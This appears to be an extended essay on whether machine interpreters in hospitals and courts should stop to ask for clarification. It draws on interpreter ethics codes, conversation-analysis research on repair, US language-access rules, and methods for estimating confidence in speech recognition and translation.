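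Claudia Angelelli followed ten interpreters at another Californian hospital and analysed almost 400 interpreted conversations for *Medical Interpreting and Cross-cultural Communication* (2004). The interpreters took an active part in the conversations, explaining medical terms and asking patients their own questions to get answers the doctor could use. Some of those questions would count as clarification requests under NCIHC's draft, but in asking others, the interpreter was partly conducting the interview.

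In *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* (2004), a study of Spanish–English hearings in Australia, Sandra Hale found that interpreters regularly left out small words such as "well" and "now" at the start of lawyers' questions. Lawyers use these words to challenge a witness or keep control of the exchange, so a question can lose some of its force without them. The interpreters had no reason to ask about the words, since they understood them and presumably thought them unimportant. These studies describe a few workplaces closely and do not establish how often interpreters elsewhere ask for clarification.

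Changes of this size can affect a jury. For *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), Susan Berk-Seligson made two recordings of the same Spanish testimony. The interpreter's English kept the witness's polite forms, such as "sir", in one recording and left them out in the other. Berk-Seligson played recordings of this kind to more than 500 people acting as jurors. The witness came across as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy in the polite version.

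The politeness experiment measures the effect of altered wording, not the effect of stopping to ask. It does support labelling the interpreter's own words, since jurors might otherwise attribute the interpreter's uncertainty to the witness too. Washington Courts tell interpreters, without offering evidence, that stopping to consult a dictionary should make the parties "all the more confident" in them because it shows a commitment to accuracy. This is plausible for an occasional question about a difficult word, but less so for an interpreter who stops every few sentences.

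### Conduit or participant

The differences between the codes reflect a long dispute about what an interpreter is. On one view, the interpreter is a conduit who carries each person's words to the other and adds nothing. Indiana Courts come close to this view when they ask interpreters to be as unobtrusive as possible and to preserve the atmosphere there would be if everyone shared a language. The conduit view treats a clarification request as a brief failure. Interpreters may make one if they cannot interpret accurately without it, and should keep it short. Understanding the accurate rendering is the listener's responsibility.

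On the other view, the interpreter is a participant. Cecilia Wadensjö developed it in *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998), using recordings of Swedish–Russian conversations in health care and police work. She argued that interpreters both relay what people say and coordinate the conversation, for example by asking someone to wait or to clarify a remark. Even an interpreter who adds nothing influences who speaks next and for how long. Asking for clarification is therefore a normal part of the job, and an interpreter can reasonably do it because the other two people are misunderstanding each other.

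Both sides can point out that the interpreter is usually the only person present who understands everything. In its 2004 code, NCIHC describes this as a position of tremendous power. Supporters of the conduit view can argue that such power needs strict limits because neither party can check how the interpreter uses it. Davidson's clinic is an example of the danger. Supporters of the participant view can reply that nobody else can see certain problems coming. In one case from the 2005 standards, a doctor tells a patient to take a medicine by mouth while the patient is fasting for religious reasons. Even if the interpreter renders every word correctly, the patient may not take the medicine. A strict conduit would say nothing, but the standards allow the interpreter to point out the conflict.

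Whether an interpreter should speak up depends largely on whether the people talking could discover the problem themselves. In court, two lawyers are there to notice vague questions and unclear answers, and a judge can order an explanation, so an interpreter who clears up confusion may interfere with their work. In a clinic, the doctor has little time and the patient may not know that anything has gone wrong, so a misunderstanding is more likely to go uncorrected if the interpreter ignores it. Hospital interpreters therefore have a better case for speaking up about other people's confusion, which explains why the conduit view has lasted longer in codes for court interpreters.

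The two views are closer on what interpreters should do about their own doubts. Under both, an interpreter could ask Raul's mother what she meant by *mareado*, as long as the doctor knew what was happening and heard the answer. Even the NCIHC draft, which gives interpreters the most freedom, says they should alert the speakers to a misunderstanding and then let the speakers resolve it directly. Answering patients' questions without telling the doctor that anyone had asked, as interpreters in Davidson's clinic did, isn't acceptable under either view.

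## Do the rules for human interpreters apply to a machine?

NCIHC and the state courts wrote their codes for people. They trust an interpreter to stop a doctor or a witness partly because the interpreter has trained for the work, has promised to be impartial and can lose a job for misusing the position. A translation app has none of these safeguards. But some of the rules exist because people forget things and get tired, and those rules may be unnecessary for a machine.

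### How much initiative should a machine have?

In *Is machine interpreting interpreting?* (2024), Franz Pöchhacker, a professor of interpreting studies in Vienna who trained as a conference interpreter, describes translation along three dimensions. Immediacy means working live, at the pace of the people talking. Embodiment means having a body and a place in the situation, and agency means being able to act on one's own initiative. A trained interpreter at Raul's bedside would have had all three, and could have raised a hand to stop the doctor. Sperber and colleagues conclude that current systems meet the standard of human interpreting only on immediacy.

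Pöchhacker treats the three features as matters of degree, and Sperber and colleagues quote him as accepting that "a degree of agency can also be attributed to machines". His position is milder than Fantinuoli (2025) suggests in *Interpreting without intelligence*, which takes him to mean that machines cannot be interpreters in the full sense. Pöchhacker borrows a measure of agency with three parts: which actions a system can take, how free and varied they are, and how far the system can influence the other people involved. A machine translator that can ask a question scores higher on all three than one that can only translate. So the useful question is which actions to give the machine, whether or not we call it an interpreter.

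Fantinuoli would apply many of the rules for human interpreters to a machine. He argues that an interpreter needs to take part in the conversation but does not strictly need a body. A machine might achieve what interpreters do by other means, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings and chess programs beat grandmasters without thinking as they do. When he attributes agency to a system, he is describing only its behaviour, not claiming that it is conscious or has intentions. In a later paper on design, he describes such a system monitoring the conversation for signs of trouble, such as noise or a sentence that doesn't fit. It weighs the risk of an error against the delay, then carries on, hedges, leaves something out or asks. It can also correct an earlier rendering if someone's reaction shows it was wrong.

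Two items on his list of desirable behaviour seem to conflict. When the stakes are high, the machine should ask what a technical term means, but it should also prefer the least invasive option. The two are compatible if "least invasive" means the smallest step that would settle the doubt. Marking *mareado* on the screen would be less invasive than asking a question, but it wouldn't tell the doctor what the mother meant.

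The chess comparison has a weakness too. An opponent's feelings don't affect whether a chess program has won, but a patient's feelings might affect the result of a consultation, because a patient who dislikes being questioned by a device may say less. Fantinuoli accepts that people may refuse such behaviour from a machine even if the machine becomes good at it. He also says that partial agency may be enough, and that a medical consultation probably needs better handling of errors than a large conference does.

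Sperber and colleagues are more cautious about copying human interpreters. They think developers could use written instructions or further training to make a machine imitate many of an interpreter's habits, and that the hardest part may be getting it to choose the right moment for each. But they ask whether users would want a perfect imitation. Users might let a human interpreter silently correct a speaker's slip but object if a machine did so, or accept it only if the screen showed the change. They could also react differently to questions from a machine than to questions from a person.

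Asking users what they want might not settle the question. Sperber and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Miriam Shlesinger in which listeners expressed no particular preference for natural intonation in an interpreter's voice, but understood noticeably more with it when she tested their comprehension. People who say they would hate to be interrupted might likewise understand each other better with a machine that interrupts. All three positions rest on concepts and earlier literature, and none of these papers reports a trial in which people used a machine that asked questions.

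### Where a machine differs from a person

Machines do not get tired, so they should not make more errors over an hour, as the conference interpreters did in the Washington manual's pilot study. Sperber and colleagues set aside interpreters' techniques for coping with exhaustion and overload, since a machine's limits are different. A machine therefore has one less reason to interrupt. But effort and embarrassment keep people from asking too often. In the interview *Cognition in Context* (Pöchhacker, Esqueda and Gorovitz, 2026), Pöchhacker says that researchers have hardly considered the mental load of asking for clarification. A machine doesn't feel that load, so nothing discourages it from asking too often unless its designers set a limit.

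A machine can also replay what it heard. Since Otto Kade in 1968, scholars have defined interpreting partly by the interpreter getting the original only once. Pöchhacker (2022), in *Interpreters and interpreting*, notes that recording has already weakened this criterion, since some interpreters record a speech and interpret it while hearing it a second time. A machine that keeps the audio should never have to ask for a repetition because it forgot something. In court, a replay would also leave the testimony unchanged. However, a replay helps little with doubts caused by noise, because the recording contains the rattling trolley as well as the word, and it doesn't help at all when the doubt is about what the speaker meant.

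A machine can show text while it speaks, which is a reason for it to interrupt aloud less often but flag uncertainty more often, especially in a video call, where people are already looking at a screen. Sperber and colleagues note that a machine can also signal a technical problem with a sound, or send several streams of speech through headphones at once. A system could therefore warn the doctor about a word without making the mother wait.

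A human interpreter who notices a puzzled look can go back and fix a rendering that seemed fine a moment earlier. Software that works from sound alone can't count on such cues, so it has more reason to flag its own uncertainty early. But it has less reason to interrupt over other people's confusion, as NCIHC's draft lets interpreters do, because it can hardly detect when a listener is confused. It may also interrupt at a terrible moment, such as while the mother is crying quietly. Fantinuoli thinks computer vision, though imperfect, is already good enough to help a system work out what people are pointing at or referring to, which would make some questions unnecessary.

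Pöchhacker suggests in the interview that machines may rarely need to ask about double meanings. He says "disambiguation is no longer a problem" for translation by large language models, because the models are so good at using the surrounding words. This is too optimistic for Raul's case, since what his mother said about fever and diabetes fits dizziness and nausea about equally well. Pöchhacker adds that human interpreters have the advantage of knowing more or less who is talking to whom, where and why.

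A machine also takes no oath and has no licence that could be revoked. Fantinuoli's 2025 paper observes that professional interpreters work within a system of responsibility, confidentiality and liability, while a machine has no direct moral or legal liability, even if the law holds its developer or the hospital responsible. Codes that let interpreters use their judgement depend on being able to hold them to account for it. A machine's lack of accountability strengthens the case for making it reveal its doubts, since nobody can later ask it why it chose "dizzy", but weakens the case for letting it explain a treatment or manage the conversation. The developer's liability could also lead to too many warnings, because a company that might be liable for a silent error, but not for wasted time, has a motive to make its product warn people constantly.

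Finally, if machines reach good results by different means from people, they will probably also fail in different ways. Listeners have some idea of how a struggling human interpreter sounds, but no such sense for software that interprets a whole consultation well and then, as in the Toronto test, tells a doctor that a congested child is "really pissed off". Fantinuoli also lists hallucinations, in which a system produces content the speaker never expressed, as an unsolved problem. Because people cannot easily predict such errors, they depend more on the machine to flag them. This argues for more flags, but only where the machine can detect the problem.

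### The case for a silent tool

A designer could accept all of this and still want the machine to keep quiet. People who open a translation app want to talk to each other, and they may resent a device that speaks for itself. A question also shifts attention and control. When the machine asks Raul's mother about *mareado*, the doctor has to wait through an exchange in Spanish, and the mother has to answer a device and may feel that it doubts her. Fantinuoli notes in the 2025 paper that even a human interpreter's interventions and timing shape the encounter. A human, though, can soften the effect with a glance or an apologetic smile.

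People can also clear up many misunderstandings themselves, as the clinician did in Hampers and colleagues' simulated visits. On this view, the machine should interpret quickly and accurately and leave misunderstandings to the speakers, who know what they mean.

The claim that users chose the tool fits the doctor better than the patient, because the hospital usually picks the system and the patient uses whatever it provides. Pöchhacker's 2022 essay describes the typical encounter in community interpreting, which includes hospital interpreting, as one between a person speaking for themselves and someone backed by an institution's power. The patient is also the one who suffers if the translation is wrong. So the patient's wishes count too, even if the doctor finds the questions irritating.

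Silence doesn't keep the machine out of the conversation either. If it says "dizzy", it has chosen between two meanings for the mother without telling her, when it could have asked which one she meant. To keep the doctor from feeling shut out, the machine could first announce its question to everyone, as hospital interpreters do.

A conversation doesn't always go more smoothly when the machine stays silent, either. Fantinuoli imagines a business meeting in which the system gets every figure and name right but runs two turns behind and doesn't make clear what "this proposal" refers to. The participants interrupt each other, go back over what they have said and eventually give up on the system and speak English, which Raul's mother could not do. The example is invented, but people do interrupt when a translation confuses them.

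The argument that people repair errors themselves is the hardest to answer, and it is right about errors that anyone can see. A machine need not stop a conversation over "between one and 2000 diapers", because the doctor will. But the speakers in Toronto missed many of the app's errors even though they knew both languages, and nothing alerted the two men in Kansas. The argument therefore justifies leaving out questions about obvious errors, but not staying silent about a fluent, plausible sentence that may be wrong.

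### What regulators and developers require

In the United States, health programmes that receive federal money must give patients with limited English meaningful access to care. The current rule, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, as of 20 July 2026), requires them to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one. It also requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

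These provisions survived an October 2025 ruling in which a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider rule on discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains that those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination, and Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026) reports that other requirements remain intact.

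Human review suits a leaflet better than a live conversation. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output, which suggests that its drafters were thinking mainly of writing. A system that transcribes speech, translates the text and reads the result aloud seems to fit that definition, but a single speech-to-speech model fits it less clearly. The definition of a qualified interpreter appears to describe a person, since it requires proven proficiency in both languages and adherence to accepted ethical principles. A hospital would therefore take a risk by counting an app as the interpreter it has to offer.

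A qualified interpreter must also work "without changes, omissions, or additions". This rule protects what the speaker said, so an interpreter can ask a question in their own name without breaking it. The profession's ethical codes, on which the definition relies, allow such questions.

Live review is possible in principle. In a 2022 essay, Pöchhacker predicts that human monitoring will remain indispensable where people's lives and liberties are at stake. He describes a person who listens to the machine's output and speaks an improved version in the same language. This monitor could fix an awkward English sentence, but someone who heard only the English would have no reason to query "He was dizzy."

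HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a nonbinding letter explaining how the department interprets its own rule, gives advice that comes closer to live use. It accepts that an emergency medical technician with no other help may use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter, provided that a qualified human checks the translation as soon as practicable. Similarly, the rule lets a hospital rely on a boy like Raul only in an emergency that threatens someone's safety or welfare, and the interpreter who arrives must confirm or supplement what he conveyed. The later check would be quicker if the machine had marked the doubtful passages in its transcript, which it could do without interrupting anyone.

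Where the rule does not require human review, the letter says that providers should warn patients that a translated document may contain errors. A similar spoken warning at the start of a consultation would take a few seconds and would not interrupt the conversation, but it would not tell the doctor whether to doubt "dizzy" or "diabetes", and people may soon forget it. The rule offers a better guide to when a specific warning matters. Officials judging whether a provider has complied must give substantial weight to how important the particular communication is to the patient, much as conference interpreters do when they decide whether to ask.

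Developers' instructions for live translation allow less initiative than any of the interpreters' codes. By Pöchhacker's measure, OpenAI's and Google's live translators have very little agency, because they cannot address the person they are translating. A hospital that wanted its machine to ask Raul's mother about *mareado* would have to add that ability itself and decide which of the interpreters' rules the machine should follow when using it.

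## How do people in ordinary conversation clear up what they did not catch?

A hospital that let its machine ask questions would also have to decide how to word them. The interpreters' codes provide a few set phrases, and Washington's includes advice to ask about a single word if only one is missing. People who share a language ask each other such questions many times a day without any code, and researchers have recorded how they do it. The researchers' term "repair" covers all the ways people in conversation deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding.

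### Who fixes the problem

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) studied a large collection of taped conversations in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. They chose the word "repair" over "correction" because there is often no mistake to correct, for example when a speaker is searching for a name. They also separated starting a repair from completing it. A speaker can do both, as in "this year, I mean this quarter", or a listener can start a repair and leave the speaker to complete it. In one recording, Ken mentions "that waiter over there", Al asks "Wait-er?" and Ken says "Waitress, sorry." Al replies "That's better", so he evidently knew the right word but let Ken supply it.

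Like Al, listeners in the recordings usually waited for the speaker to finish and seldom broke in to point out a problem. They often left a short silence, which speakers regularly used to correct themselves. Speakers therefore get the first chance to fix their own words, and a question from the listener gives them another. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) explains this pattern by the work it saves. A listener who corrects someone usually needs extra turns, and the speaker still has to accept the correction, which Raul's mother could not do with an English word.

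Asking a speaker to clarify does not always work. When a boy called Steven skipped from six to eleven while counting to ten in a game of tag, another child asked "Eleven? Eight, nine, ten?" and Steven repeated the wrong number. He said "seven" only after a third child asked "Eleven?" In another conversation, Roger asked Ken what he thought, Ken said "Hm?" and Roger answered "Forget it." A patient who finds it hard to speak up might give up just as easily. Schegloff and colleagues note that people regularly take such requests as the start of a disagreement. If the machine responds to the mother's account of her husband's family with "Diabetes?", she may think that someone doubts her.

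### How much understanding is enough

Clark and Brennan use the word "grounding" for the process by which two people come to believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara, "Do you and your husband have a car?" She says "have a car?" and answers "no" only after he says "yeah". On their account, Alan had spoken the words of a question but had not managed to ask it until Barbara understood him.

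Speakers look for signs that they have been understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a reply that fits. A reply that doesn't fit usually reveals a misunderstanding. This check failed at the Kansas traffic stop because "yes" fitted either version of the question.

How much understanding people need depends on the content. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time. People also break an address into short pieces, wait for the other person to repeat each piece, and spell out unusual names. A machine interpreter could reasonably confirm a dose or a surname in these ways even when it was fairly confident, and leave a doubtful word in a greeting unchecked. But two people can have different standards. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who is teaching his five-year-old son a game and keeps checking long after the boy thinks he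 has understood. A doctor and a patient may differ in the same way, and it would be unclear whose standard the machine should meet.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that speakers and listeners try to minimise their combined effort. A speaker will often say something rough and let the listener ask about it, because planning a flawless sentence would take more effort than a short exchange. On this view, questions are a normal part of efficient conversation. The argument depends on questions taking little effort, though, and they take more effort through an interpreter than between two people who share a language.

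### Three ways to ask

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, measured how often people ask for clarification and what form their requests take. They filmed relaxed conversations among family and friends in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Russian, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours, listeners asked the speaker to repeat, clarify or confirm something 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes, so people tolerate many interruptions from family and friends. At that rate, a 15-minute consultation would contain about 11 requests, though the rate may be different in a clinic, where patients may be more reluctant to ask. The count also leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed.

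All 12 languages had the same three kinds of request for clarification, which made up 92 percent of cases on average. With an open request, such as "Huh?", the listener signals only that there was a problem. With a restricted request, such as "Who?", the listener asks about one part of what the speaker said. With a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", the listener proposes an answer for the speaker to confirm. *Is "Huh?" a Universal Word?* (2013) lists words much like "huh?" in 31 languages, so the open kind hardly needs translating.

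Suppose an aid worker says, "We need to collect some demographics on this area," and the listener misses the word "demographics". The table shows what the aid worker would have to do to answer each kind of request.

| Request | What the speaker has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| "What?" (open request) | Say the whole sentence again | The speaker doesn't know which word caused the trouble and may say it just as unclearly |
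| "Collect some what?" (restricted request) | Say one word | The listener may have misheard "collect some" as well |
| "Did you say demographics?" (restricted offer) | Say yes or no | A wrong guess leads to a further exchange, or a hurried speaker agrees to it |

Requests that are easier for the listener to make leave more work for the speaker. Across the 12 languages, open requests averaged 3.7 written characters, restricted requests 10.4 and offers 13.0. The speaker's replies, measured relative to what they had first said, got shorter in the same order. People still chose the most specific request they could. Dingemanse and colleagues see some altruism in this, since a selfish listener would always say "Huh?"

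Listeners used open requests more when they had less information about what was said. The estimated chance that a request would be open was 39 percent in good conditions, 78 percent when there was noise, and 76 percent when the listener was busy with something else. If an open request did not settle the problem, the chance that the next request would also be open was only about 17 percent.

The request and the reply together took about as long as the original remark, whichever kind of request the listener used. A specific request therefore moved work from the speaker to the listener without saving much time overall. The extra work matters little for a machine, which is a reason for it to ask specific questions. But people still have to listen to the question, and the machine can ask a specific one only if it recognized the rest of the sentence correctly.

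A specific question also has to be about the right thing. In an exchange recorded by Schegloff and colleagues, one speaker said that a cousin taught at Columbia. The listener asked "Columbia?" and got a yes, which confirmed the word but not the place. The listener then asked "You mean Manhattan?" That guess was wrong, but it prompted an explanation. Asking Raul's mother "*Mareado?*" would likewise confirm the word but not what she meant by it.

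### What people ask when a word is missing

Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg (2013), in *Modelling Human Clarification Strategies*, put people in roughly the position of an unsure machine interpreter. They took 925 English utterances from acted conversations between English and Arabic speakers using a speech translator called IraqComm. The speech recogniser had misrecognised one stretch of each utterance, and the researchers replaced that stretch with "XXX". Three online workers read each utterance, said whether they would carry on or stop to ask, and wrote the question they would use.

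The workers carried on more often than they asked. They asked 38 percent of the time when one word was missing and 48 percent when several were. They were more likely to ask if they thought the missing word was a noun or an adjective, and to continue if they thought it was a small grammatical word. One reason may be that nouns are hard to guess. In an earlier report on 475 of the utterances, Stoyanchev and colleagues' *Clarification Questions with Feedback* (2012), people guessed a missing noun correctly only 10 percent of the time but a missing verb 48 percent of the time, probably because most of the missing verbs were forms of "be", "do" and "have".

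This would be a sensible starting point for a machine interpreter, since symptoms, drugs and body parts are mostly nouns. But it would be a poor rule to follow strictly, because a small grammatical word can determine whether a patient takes a tablet before or after a meal.

The workers often disagreed about when to stop. All three made the same choice in 39 percent of cases, whereas three people choosing independently at the same overall rates would have agreed a little under 30 percent of the time. A designer therefore can't simply copy what people do, at least not from judgements like these, because the workers saw single written sentences and didn't know what might happen if they guessed wrong.

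When one word was missing, about three-quarters of the questions were targeted, meaning they asked about the gap itself, as in "The problem with what?" But the researchers had told the workers to be as specific as possible. They acknowledge in *Towards Natural Clarification Questions in Dialogue Systems*, a later paper on the same questions, that the figure reflects what the workers were able to ask, not what they would have preferred to ask. The gap was also marked for the workers.

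Some targeted questions went wrong because the person asking had misjudged what was missing. One worker read "XXX signs on the road are very important" and asked "What type of signs?", but the missing word was "having". The speaker would have had to work out what the question was about, which a simple "What?" would have avoided.

Stoyanchev and colleagues then wrote rules for turning a sentence with a gap into a question, and asked people to rate the resulting questions for 84 sentences alongside questions that people had written. Raters gave both sets about 3.3 or 3.4 out of 5 when asked if they would prefer the question to a request to repeat the whole sentence, a fairly mild preference. The wording mattered more than whether a person or the rules had produced it. Short questions such as "Which plans?" averaged 4.0. When the gap came at the start of a sentence, the rules produced questions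 such as "What about 'are you going'?", which averaged 2.1. A machine that can't form a clear targeted question would do better to ask for a repetition.

### Getting by without asking

People who can't make out what someone said do not always admit it. In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze (2003) studied eight pairs of Swedish speakers. One person in each pair had to find the way around a simulated campus, and the other, the operator, gave directions. The operators could not hear their partners. They read the output of a speech recogniser with a word error rate of about 42 percent. Words appeared darker when the recogniser was more confident about them.

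When the operators understood nothing of an utterance, they signalled this only about a third of the time. About as often, they gave the next direction or asked a new question about what their partner could see, such as "Can you see a restaurant sign?" *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, Skantze's fuller account, reports that these new questions worked best, because the operators were more likely to understand at least part of the next reply. Asking for a repetition could fail. When one person said "that's right", repeating it didn't help because the recogniser's language model did not cover the phrase.

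The more often an operator signalled a failure to understand, the worse the other person thought they had done at the task. The number of actual failures made no measurable difference, and most people believed the operator had almost always understood them.

Skantze's study had only eight pairs and poor speech recognition, so the exact results may not hold for current systems. His operators also had a map and a goal, so they could work out where someone was without knowing exactly what the person had said, whereas an interpreter has to convey what the person said. If a machine missed the mother's word and asked whether Raul had a fever, it would be conducting the doctor's interview, as some of the hospital interpreters in Angelelli's recordings did.

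Skantze also describes experiments in which David Schlangen and Raquel Fernández (2007) masked random bits of speech with noise. People asked for clarification much more often when taking dictation than when solving a problem together, even with the same amount of noise. Interpreting is closer to dictation, because the words themselves matter.

People can be just as reluctant to ask when they heard the words clearly but the words have two possible meanings. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 typed conversations in which an "architect" told a "builder" how to arrange coloured blocks in a version of the game Minecraft. Annotators had marked 16 expressions that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end", and the builders asked about none of them. They did ask when an instruction left out something they needed, as in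 "what color blocks?" They also often built something and then checked it with "like that?"

The researchers gave the same conversations to several language models, up to the points where a question might have been useful. Depending on the model, the models asked relevant questions about zero to five of the 16 expressions. In one case, the architect mentioned "the previous one" and a model asked which of two things that meant. The human builder had guessed wrong and had to redo the work. The models did not adopt the builders' habit of acting first and checking afterwards.

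These results don't show that models are better than people at deciding when to ask. The models' instructions required a question if anything might be unclear, and nobody measured whether their questions would have helped. The models were also small or old, so newer ones may behave differently.

The builders' guesses were reasonable because the architect could see each block and quickly correct a mistake. Raul's mother could not have seen that the doctor had heard the wrong symptom. A machine interpreter therefore has more reason than the builders did to ask which of two meanings was intended, if the two would lead the listener to do different things.

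### When a third person is waiting

In ordinary conversation, the person who asks needs the answer, but when a machine interpreter asks Raul's mother about *mareado*, the doctor needs it. How precise the answer has to be depends on what the doctor is trying to find out. The machine may have little information about that, and the mother may not know either.

The doctor also has to wait. *Repair* (2018), an introduction to the subject, explains that a listener's request suspends the talk around it. Two people who share a language both know why they have paused, but the translator that Stoyanchev and colleagues were developing would question the speaker before the other person heard any translation. A doctor using it would hear no English until the machine and the mother had finished. Clark and Brennan warn that people read meaning into even brief delays, and may think someone has dropped out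 of the conversation or is implying something worse. The doctor might decide that the mother was being evasive or that the machine had broken.

Announcing the question to both people, as hospital interpreters do, prevents this but adds a sentence. Clarifying then takes longer than it would between friends and also takes up a third person's time, so one request every 1.4 minutes would be far too many for most interpreted conversations.

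The mother may also misjudge why the machine is asking. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, a 2024 study of repair in Vietnamese, notes that the form of a request affects where it places responsibility for the trouble. If the machine says only "He felt what?", the mother may think that she spoke badly or that the doctor didn't believe her. "The interpreter did not hear one word" makes it clear that the problem lies with the machine.

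The doctor's requests for clarification also become harder to understand. Between two people, "Sorry?" refers to what the other person has just said. If the doctor says it after hearing the machine's English, the doctor may have missed the machine's words or may not understand what the mother meant. Repeating the English would solve the first problem without troubling the mother, but if the translation was wrong, the doctor would hear the same error again. The machine could repeat the English first, then ask the mother if the doctor still seemed unsure.

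Finally, the machine has to fit the answer back into the original sentence and translate the whole thing. When two people talk directly, a one-word reply such as "Demographics" is enough because the listener already has the rest of the sentence, but someone waiting for a translation has heard none of it.

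## Can a machine tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A machine interpreter can ask Raul's mother about *mareado* only if it has some sign that it may have the word wrong. Researchers have several ways to produce such a sign, but each misses some kinds of error.

### What a confidence score should mean

A confidence score of 0.8 is easy to use if it means what it appears to mean. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the words that a well-calibrated recogniser scores at 0.8, about 80 percent are right. To measure it, researchers sort a system's outputs into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

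ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of outputs in bin i and N is the total number. Suppose a recogniser transcribes 100 words:

| Words in the bin | Average confidence | Words that were right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 57 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.06. This average is small even though the score is off by 30 points in the last bin, which contains the words the interpreter most needs to ask about. For this reason, Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, also report the largest gap in any bin.

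A speech recogniser's confidence scores can be much less reliable on unfamiliar speech. In one study, a recogniser trained on audiobooks gave word scores with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.67 percent on other audiobooks but 23.84 percent on recordings made by volunteers. A small add-on program that adjusts the scores reduced the second figure only to 18.62 percent after learning from audiobooks, but to 2.27 percent after learning from volunteers' recordings. A hospital would therefore probably need recordings of its own patients to get reliable scores. Even then, the recogniser can't score a word it left out, so if it drops a "no", the transcript contains no low-scoring word to ask about.

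A recogniser's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not show which words are wrong. If it scored every word at 0.9 and got 90 percent of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong words would have the same score. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) found a similar problem in Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. When they added noise louder than the speech, 10 to 20 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong despite a confidence above 0.7. Their correction cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.086 to 0.036 but barely improved how well the scores separated right tokens from wrong ones. With the cut-off set so that wrong tokens were accepted and right ones rejected at the same rate, that rate fell only from 28.8 to 27.8 percent.

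### Probabilities and quality estimates

The recogniser writes its transcript one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The simplest confidence score is the probability of the chosen token, which the recogniser has already calculated. If the trolley drowned out the middle of the mother's word, the recogniser might give *mareado* 0.48 and *amarillo* 0.45, and the system could ask her to repeat it. Engineers also use entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the alternatives. Both measures suit doubts about what was heard, as long as the noise is not too severe.

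Probabilities are less informative about a translation, because a sentence can usually be translated well in several ways. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, explain that a model may divide its probability among synonyms. If "dizzy", "light-headed" and "giddy" share it, each gets a low probability although all three are acceptable. They tested two open models on translations from English into five languages, in which human annotators had marked the errors. Their methods for flagging wrong tokens had F1 scores between 0.02 and 0.23, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of flagged tokens that were wrong with the share of wrong tokens that were flagged.

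Some of those methods asked the model how confident it was in each word, which worked about as well as reading its probabilities. Both models date from 2024, but the confidence of newer ones is also unevenly reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading language models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, and most overconfident on hard tasks. Neither study tested interpreting, but if the pattern holds there, a model's stated confidence would be least reliable on the difficult sentences where a doctor most needs it.

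In quality estimation, a separate model reads the source and the translation, without a correct version for comparison, and predicts the rating a human judge would give. Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, built a fast version that is trained to predict the human rating and, at the same time, how far its prediction will be from that rating. Predicting the error adds almost no computation. The usual alternative is to run the estimator up to 100 times with random parts switched off and measure how much its predictions vary, which would take too long in a conversation.

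In the setting that predicted errors best, the predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with human ratings, as high as an ordinary estimator's. The predicted errors had a correlation of 0.23 with the true errors. Both correlations are far below a perfect 1, so the predictions are weak evidence about any one sentence. A second version of the program stops calculating once its answer has settled, which halves the computation with a small loss of accuracy. That would help a live system more than overnight document checking.

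These estimators read text, and in a live conversation the text comes from a speech recogniser. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a standard estimator agreed less with human judges when it read automatic transcripts instead of human ones, with agreement falling from 0.346 to 0.286. *HydraQE* (2026) reports that working directly from the audio can give better estimates. But Züfle's team found that estimators with access to the audio tended not to use it. When the right translation depended on the speaker's gender or intonation, existing audio-based tools did no better than chance. Such a tool could easily miss the difference between "He took the tablets?" and "He took the tablets."

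### Comparing several versions

A system can also translate the same speech several times, with some randomness, and check whether the versions agree in meaning. Suppose it produces ten English versions of the mother's sentence, with Raul dizzy or light-headed in six and feeling sick in four. A program groups the versions by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups: −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If all ten meant "dizzy", in whatever words, the entropy would be 0. This measure, called semantic entropy, avoids the problem with synonyms.

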